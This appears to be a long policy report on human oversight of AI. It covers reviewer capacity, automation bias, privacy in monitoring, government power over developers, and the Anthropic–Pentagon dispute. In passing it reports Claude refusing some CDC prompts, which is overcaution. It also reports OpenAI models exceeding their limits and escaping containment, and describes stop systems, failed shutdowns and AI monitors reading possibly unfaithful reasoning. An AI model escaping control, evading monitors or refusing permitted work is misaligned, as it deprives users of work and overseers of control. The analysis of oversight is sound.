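She fails Sterz and colleagues' test because she lacks causal power, however well informed and conscientious she is. Rosenbacke and colleagues use almost exactly this example. They ask who can stop training or deployment, and they exclude anyone who can only recommend a stop or request a delay. The EDPS describes a similar failure in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust pupils' grades. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

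The developer might still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions through its chief executive, who understands the model, accepts responsibility and releases it anyway. They accept this kind of result. In their example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is therefore culpable. Their account works well for identifying who is responsible, but a model can be under meaningful human control and still be dangerous.

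The safety lead has real influence, because no chief executive wants to explain a disaster that followed a written warning, and a record of her objections is worth having. But her influence depends on the chief executive, who has the strongest commercial reasons to go ahead. A formal veto would help only if she could realistically use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the economic cost and reputational damage of intervening among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, and both are very large a week before a launch.

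### Decisions that should stay with people

Some people think human oversight should require more than a human who can intervene. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that humans should keep the final say, or at least review decisions, in areas such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice. There are four main arguments for this, and some weaken more than others as machines become more accurate.

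The argument from error is that people catch machines' mistakes. It gets weaker as the machine improves, and if the machine becomes more accurate than people, requiring a human decision causes extra mistakes. But it also matters whether the mistakes fall on the same people. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If all ten instead use one model that wrongly rejects 5%, and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is one in 20. Real recruiters share prejudices, so the difference is smaller in practice, but a more accurate model can still cause every employer to reject the same qualified people.

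The argument from dignity is that a person should not be treated as an object. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) notes that a fully automated decision usually takes no further information about the person's situation into account, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply dignity when assessing such systems. The argument does not depend on the error rate. It supports giving people a chance to explain themselves to someone who can respond, but it gives little support to review by the clerk with 72 seconds, who also treats applicants as numbers.

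A related but more specific argument is that a fair process requires reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Laws often take this approach. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that 20 restrict solely automated decisions, and 12 of those explicitly let a person request human intervention afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that people value such procedures for more than catching mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Offering an appeal to a human raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 16 percentage points, nearly regardless of the error rate. Involving a human in the decision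 raised it by 27 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The experiment did not include a system with fewer than 10% wrongful rejections, and people's preferences do not by themselves establish a right. Still, the result counts against the idea that applicants will stop wanting an appeal once the software is good enough.

The argument from responsibility is that someone must answer for a grave decision, and a machine cannot be punished or make amends. The argument still holds if machines become more accurate, because even rare errors have victims. It requires a responsible person somewhere in the process, but not necessarily a human decision in every case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that holding people responsible for what they could not control is unfair and hard to enforce in court.

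Together, these arguments most strongly support human decisions where the harm is grave or irreversible and the person's own account matters, as when sentencing someone to prison or removing a child from a family. For a parking permit, an automated decision with a quick human appeal is probably enough.

### When oversight means reading private conversations

Overseeing a model can require someone to read what people tell it, including things they would not tell a friend. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. A developer that respects human rights should check that any such reading is lawful, necessary and proportionate, which are the tests human rights lawyers apply to interference with privacy.

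*Legality* requires a clear basis in law. For a developer, the equivalent is to comply with data protection law and publish specific rules on what staff may read, when, and who must approve it. A statement that the company "may use conversations to improve its services" is too vague for a user to know what to expect.

*Necessity* requires that no less intrusive method would work as well. Monitoring AI agents in a developer's own tests rarely raises a problem, since the logs should contain little private information about outsiders. For customers' conversations, a program can screen them first, and staff can then read only the relevant passages with the names removed. Automated screening still intrudes on privacy, but less than having staff read every conversation.

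*Proportionality* requires that the benefit justify the intrusion that remains. The chatbot in the earlier example has 12 billion conversations a week, of which 12,000 lead to grave harm. If a screening program flags one conversation in 10,000, staff have 1.2 million to read each week. Even if the program catches every dangerous conversation, 99% of those it flags are harmless. Reading them all at the clerk's pace of 400 a day would take 600 people working five days a week. Preventing deaths may justify this, provided the reviewers see only short extracts and can do something useful about what they find, but finding out which users are criticising the company would not.

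Outside oversight can let more people read users' conversations. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees, which could include those conversations. Evaluators can learn a lot from test results, incident records and statistics, so they should start there and open conversations only when they need more to answer their question. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor read a developer's decision records in full while the public sees a summary. This is mainly meant to protect sensitive evidence and staff who object to a decision, but it would also protect users.

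## Whether human overseers can do the job

An overseer can have the power, information and time the job requires and still do it badly. Researchers usually test this by giving people a machine's recommendations, some of them wrong or biased, and recording what they decide. Most of these experiments concern single decisions, such as whom to hire, so they are only indirect evidence about people who supervise thousands of AI agents.

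### Professionals who knew the system was biased

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on hiring and lending, run in 2023 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to pay back. The team used the results to train models that recommend applicants. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

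The team then had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models about equally often. Without advice, they favoured women. Advice from the fair model removed that preference, while advice from the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

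*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same team (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), reports that even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, people picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The team therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting of them. They overrode the fair model partly to choose the kind of people they already preferred. A company that looked only at how often its reviewers disagreed with the generic model would have concluded that they were thinking independently, and missed the discrimination.

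The professionals earned about €4 to €6 each, so the stakes were small, and adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job. But interviews with 13 participants suggest that oversight may be no better in real workplaces. These participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Under EU law, overseers are supposed to protect the rights of job applicants, even when their own employer is the one rejecting them.

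A University of Washington experiment on racial bias found much stronger deference, with participants following biased AI advice up to 90% of the time. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, first without AI and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary by an AI vendor, gives the sample as 528 people. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that even people who thought poorly of the AI shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

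The two experiments probably had different results because of how similar the candidates were. In the American one, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants gave up nothing obvious by following the AI. The European professionals compared people who differed in education, income and interview score. A recommendation is likely to matter most when the overseer has no other reason to choose, and in those cases nobody can detect bias by reading one file.

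### Pairing people with a more accurate machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns:

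| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. People who could barely spot a fake review couldn't reliably correct a program that was better at it.

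Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The team's checks on the agents' work were also small. Still, the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely different set of studies.

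The finding becomes more important as models improve, because they will outperform people at more tasks. It does not follow that human overseers should be removed, because the averages generally give a grave mistake no more weight than a trivial one. A reviewer who wrongly overturns ten decisions about parking permits and prevents one child's wrongful removal from a family has lowered the system's accuracy but probably done more good than harm.

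### Automation bias and loss of skill

If the model is wrong once in every 200 cases, the clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day gets two wrong ones a day. At first he reads every file, and in 398 of the 400 cases the reading changes nothing. His manager counts closed cases, so he begins to skim. After a few months he treats the absence of a warning as a sign that the file is fine.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* describes two kinds of error that people overseeing an automated system are likely to make. They may fail to act because the system gave no alert (an omission error), or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it (a commission error). Police in London made commission errors with live facial recognition, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

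Skill fades more slowly. The clerk no longer assesses applications from scratch, so he gets less practice, and a colleague who joins after the software arrives may never learn how. But the cases the model can't handle are often the hardest, so the office will rely most on the clerk's judgement when he is out of practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation installs a machine because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Green adds that judging a machine's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

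The evidence for automation bias is stronger than the evidence that overseers of modern AI lose their skills. Bainbridge was writing about much older machines, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time. An employer could find out fairly cheaply by having reviewers decide some cases each month without the model and comparing the results over a few years.

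### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. They reassure officials and the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and shift the blame for its mistakes from the people who chose it to the person operating it.

His example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But if the score may only inform sentences that judges would have passed anyway, there is no reason to use it. If it changes sentences, judges have to notice when it is wrong, and the evidence suggests they do this poorly.

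The shift of blame is clearest in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The technology companies also blamed the operators. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had decided to give detectives a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

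A frontier developer could shift blame in the same way. If its terms of use require a person to review every hiring decision, a supermarket manager who has a minute for each review can be blamed for missing the model's faults.

Green would require institutions to justify the system itself. If officials trust an algorithm only if staff often override it, they should improve it or stop using it. Before adopting an algorithm, they should produce evidence that their planned oversight will work and let the public review it. This is more reasonable than abolishing overseers, because they sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the erroneous scores from a program that assesses the risk to children.

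### Ten million actions a day

A developer may not have enough reviewers, even if they are good at the job. Suppose its agents take 10 million actions a day, and a monitoring program flags 1% of them for a person to check. At two minutes each, those 100,000 reviews would take about 3,333 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 417 people working without breaks. Covering every day of the week with staff who work five days would take about 583 people. If the agents' work grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the number of reviewers needed also grows tenfold.

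A large developer could pay for 583 reviewers, but it would struggle to keep them attentive. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million actions are harmful and the program flags 950 of them. Each reviewer checks 240 actions a day, of which two or three are harmful. Like the clerk, the reviewers will learn that looking closely rarely uncovers a problem, and none of them will see the 50 harmful actions that the program missed.

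### What OpenAI can stop

OpenAI slowed its work in 2026 after its models exceeded the limits set for them. In August it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold. After another incident on 20 September, it suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools until 1 October.

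OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central stop system that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a running job has to request computing from the model repeatedly. Once someone, or a monitoring program, marks the job for stopping, the system refuses its next request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store permissions for a short time before checking them again. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it is working again.

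The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company has separate ways to take down the models it offers to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

This improves technical control, but stopping a model's output does not undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email or changing a file on someone else's computer. OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in September, and it failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an independently observed test, which would be better evidence than the company's own figure of 35 seconds.

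### Deciding when to stop

The September incident also shows why a fast stop is not enough. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, even though people knew of the alert and had the power to stop the run. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the shutdown had worked, which would be an omission error.

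OpenAI already had a sensible rule for such cases. The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI's responders pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A confused or hesitant responder therefore ends up stopping the model. But the run on 20 September continued for far more than 30 minutes after a person had seen the alert, so the rule either did not cover that run or did not work.

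How readily an overseer should stop a system also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a needless pause costs a developer $1 million and a missed escape costs $1 billion. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about one in 1,000, so nearly all pauses could be false alarms. An engineer on call may find it hard to defend the tenth false alarm to a manager. The company also has a reason to set the threshold too high, because it pays for the pause while much of the damage from an escape would fall on outsiders.

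Choosing the threshold in advance can reduce that pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a fixed amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. OpenAI is moving toward this approach and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. However, a preset trigger works only for dangers someone foresaw, and people would still have to decide when it is safe to restart.

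### Ways to help overseers

Better interfaces are the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024. In their 2026 analysis, people improved more with AI that provided explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The European professionals saw how each trait affected an applicant's grade, and the bias still influenced them. A more promising design has reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. Green cites experiments in which this helped, though it takes up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

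Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The European professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, along with monitoring outcomes for bias, but they did not test any of these measures in their experiment.

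The case for protecting reviewers has even less experimental support and comes mostly from other industries. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it. The comparison is reasonable, but a Toyota worker can usually see the faulty part. A reviewer who suspects a model is misbehaving has weaker evidence and would be stopping something far more expensive.

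AI can also review AI. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described automated detectors that pass suspicious activity to stronger automated investigators, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI puts the compute overhead at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is the only one of the remedies with evidence from inside a frontier developer. However, the test covered only kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about, and the company graded the results itself. The monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub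 Pachocki, has said does not always accurately reflect the model's motives.

If automated review works well enough, people can concentrate on fewer, more serious decisions. If the monitors in the earlier example sent people only 2,000 of the 10 million actions, and each got 30 minutes instead of two, the work would take 125 people instead of 417. Experiments give some support for dividing work this way. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this was a correlation across studies. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

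A developer's most serious decisions, such as whether to continue a large training run or release a model, are also its rarest. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal to work towards. Reviewers can spend days on such a document and consult experts, which a clerk with 400 files cannot do. They will also face much more commercial pressure to approve than the clerk does.

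## When a government is the customer or gives the order

A government can put more pressure on a developer than a launch date can. The state that must protect people's rights may also buy a model, use it in war or policing, or order the developer to change or withdraw it, so the authority that should stop an abuse may be the one committing it. Human oversight also becomes harder, because an army may see a developer as a danger to military operations if the developer can restrict or stop its own model.

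### When national law and human rights conflict

Under Principle 23, a company that cannot both obey national law and fully respect human rights should honour those rights as far as it can and be able to show what it tried. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses, such as torture, as a matter of legal compliance, so a sales team cannot weigh that risk against revenue like an ordinary business risk.

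A law that permits a use rarely requires a company to supply it, so many apparent conflicts are not real. If the law lets a government buy people's location records, a developer can still lawfully decline to analyse them. A real conflict arises when the government can compel the company, for example by ordering it to hand over users' conversations.

In armed conflict, companies should also respect the standards of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and do everything feasible to check that a target is military. A developer therefore needs to know more about how an army uses its model than about how a supermarket does, but it usually has less information about military use.

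The Principles also cover governments as buyers. Under Principle 6, states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) gives its member companies more detailed rules for handling government demands. A company should ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis and the name of the responsible official. It should interpret the demand narrowly, ask the government to change it if it is too broad, and consider going to court if it appears unlawful or inconsistent with human rights standards. The company should also tell affected users where the law allows.

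GNI wrote these rules for cases where a government wants content removed or users' data handed over. The same steps make sense when a government orders a developer to drop a safeguard or withdraw a model. They are less useful for deciding which military uses to refuse.

### Two exceptions in a Pentagon contract

Anthropic faced that decision in its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

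Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A developer can cut off a hiring vendor that uses its API, but Anthropic had nearly all of its leverage over the Department before delivery.

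In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

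Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a security risk and the other implied it was essential to national security.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both announced these orders on social media without citing a statute. Five days later Anthropic received a formal letter that did cite one. The day the letter arrived, the Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Michael had written the memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security two days before he sent that email.

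### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin ruled mostly in its favour on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

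| Issue | District court | Appeals court majority |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Whether Anthropic poses that risk | No, because it cannot change a model it has delivered | The Department had good grounds to think so, because Anthropic shapes each new version |
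| Why the government acted | Largely to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had notice | Before the designation | Afterwards was acceptable, because the Department had to move quickly |

The appeals court's reading creates a problem for human oversight. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. Every frontier developer shapes its models' behaviour through training, so any developer that also insists on limits could receive the same designation. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being designated too.

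For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the appeals panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

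The judges ruled on procurement law, free speech and fair procedure, and neither court decided whether the disputed uses would violate human rights. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The people the military might use a model to watch or target were not parties to the case.

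### The case for letting the government decide

Unlike a president, Anthropic's chief executive cannot be removed by voters. If every supplier added its own exceptions, limits on the use of force would depend partly on which company won which contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position.

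The appeals court majority worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly in the middle of an operation. A similar problem occurred on a small scale in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected bad faith, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but such a fault would be more serious if it were discovered during a battle.

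At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had also raised the unpredictability of AI, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unpredictability is a reason for caution about every frontier model. The government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

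A better argument comes from Michael's account of the negotiations. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concern only broad areas of use. But if Michael's account is right, the person answering the phone would have been making an operational decision. A supplier's limits are much easier to defend when it fixes them before the sale and does not decide on exceptions during an operation.

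### The case for a supplier's refusal

Anthropic's best reply is that a lawful use can still violate people's rights. Amodei points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, at a scale legislators did not foresee. Under the Guiding Principles, companies are responsible for respecting human rights even where national law permits an abuse, so a developer that agrees to "all lawful uses" may still be contributing to one.

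Amodei argues that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. A developer that believed this and still sold its model for that purpose could foresee civilian deaths, and would find it hard to deny contributing to them.

One developer's refusal also does not block a use while the government has other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many others, and OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon became public within hours of the break. If every frontier developer refused the same lawful use, the objection that unelected executives were making defence policy would be much stronger.

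However, Anthropic's two limits are narrower than human rights law. The limit on mass surveillance protects only Americans, although everyone has a right to privacy. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work without such a limit, but a developer that followed the Guiding Principles would also have to consider mass surveillance of people abroad. The limit on fully autonomous weapons rests mainly on doubts about reliability. Amodei accepts that these weapons may one day be critical to national defence, so this limit could disappear as models improve.

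NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Department could therefore accept the exceptions without changing its stated plans. The exceptions would still be useful because the next secretary may have other intentions, and a contract term stays in force until both sides agree to change it.

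The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei accepts that the Department may choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition. The government has a strong case for choosing its suppliers, and the Department could have ended the contract on that basis. Barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, made the Department's systems no more reliable than ending the contract would have. Lin also found no evidence that national security required the ban, so the government's case for punishing a company that refuses is weak.

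### Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Palantir's Maven system uses AI to help find and select targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

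Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

It is therefore not established that Maven proposed the school as a target or that Claude processed any information about it. The fault may have been an old record that people would have trusted even without AI. Palantir has an interest in denying blame, so its statement proves little. But the reports of over-reliance don't show a software fault either, because people can rely too much on a system that works as intended.

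Amodei's answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the Department does with Claude. It also shows how little due diligence a developer can do after such a sale. Anthropic could ask the Department for its findings, and any developer could make incident reports a condition of future military contracts, but the developer would depend on the customer to write them honestly.

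Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions, and Amodei has said the same. If so, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have prevented the strike, because it covers only weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

The claim that a human decides also leaves out most of what matters about the decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more time than that, because officers work in parallel and may have prepared many targets long before. Ten teams sharing the work equally would have had about 14 minutes per target. An investigator would need to know how long the approving officer had, whether the screen showed how old the intelligence was, and whether anyone could have delayed the strike to check it. An officer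 who approved a target from an outdated file made the final decision, but may have had no way of knowing that the building was a school.

### The June order against Anthropic's models

Governments can also give a developer direct orders. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

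The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects individuals, not companies, so its tests of legality and necessity do not protect Anthropic itself. But Anthropic's users have a right to seek and receive information, and the US Constitution entitles companies to due process.

The order meets one requirement of legality reasonably well, because US law lets the government control technology exports for national security. But a legal rule should also let people foresee how officials will apply it. This order came without a clear process or standard of evidence, so other developers could not tell from it what would lead to another.

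Whether the withdrawal was necessary depends on the danger. If the models gave foreign attackers serious help in breaking into hospitals, withdrawing the models for 19 days could be proportionate. The government would still have to explain why a narrower step, such as switching off certain features or blocking certain customers, would not have worked. Outsiders cannot judge this without the evidence, or at least a summary of it.

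Lin's order in the Pentagon case gives a useful standard for due process. Before labelling an organisation a security risk, the government must notify it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing, unless there is a particular need for urgency. There may well be such a need when a dangerous model is already in public use. Even then, the developer should get reasons and a chance to answer soon afterwards, which the appeals court thought Anthropic had received in the Pentagon case. If the Commerce Department gave Anthropic neither, the June order fails even this more lenient standard.

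Supporters of human oversight want someone outside the company to be able to stop a dangerous model, as the government did in June, so they should be careful about what they object to in that intervention. Keeping this power but requiring written reasons, an expiry date and a quick independent review each time it is used would be better than leaving the decision to developers alone.

### Government access before release

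A separate executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Developers will find a voluntary request hard to refuse when they have just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market.

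The framework is easier to justify as necessary than the withdrawal order. A month of testing is a mild measure if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and it could prevent the need for a sudden withdrawal later.

The framework does badly on legality because nobody can foresee how officials will apply secret rules. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Due process is also a problem, since a developer that "voluntarily" delays a release may have no formal decision to challenge in court.

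Officials might ask a developer to hold back a model for a month because they have found that it can design a dangerous virus, or because they dislike how it answers questions about the president. The public would see the same delay in both cases. A developer that followed GNI's rules would ask for the request and its legal basis in writing, and would at least publish how many such requests it had received.

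### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

International rules could settle part of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon by defining which autonomous weapons are lawful. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing such rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

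Until governments agree on a text, "any lawful use" of an autonomous weapon means any use that general humanitarian law allows, as the government using the weapon interprets that law. A supplier can add limits by contract, but only for its own product.

The experts will also have to decide what human control requires. If the rules require only that a person approve each strike, an army could comply by having an officer approve targets from outdated files. To protect a school like the one in Minab, the rules would have to cover what officers know about the target and how much time they have to check it.

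## How international forums set expectations for developers

Governments alone will decide the outcome of the talks on autonomous weapons. Most other international requests to frontier developers come from multistakeholder forums. These are meetings or processes in which governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts take part.

### Agenda, speakers, drafters and signatories

Taking part in a forum can mean setting the agenda, speaking, drafting the text or signing it. A group that speaks for three minutes and never sees a draft may change nothing. A company that helps draft a text but doesn't sign it has shaped other companies' duties without accepting any itself.

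The usual argument for these forums is that inclusion makes their results legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept them. People who will live with a rule should have a say in it, and they often know things that officials don't. IHRB told the UN in May that people left out of such discussions know about harms from particular companies' practices and should help find solutions. Companies have useful knowledge too. For example, a developer knows best how quickly it can shut a model down. Companies may also be more likely to keep promises they helped to word.

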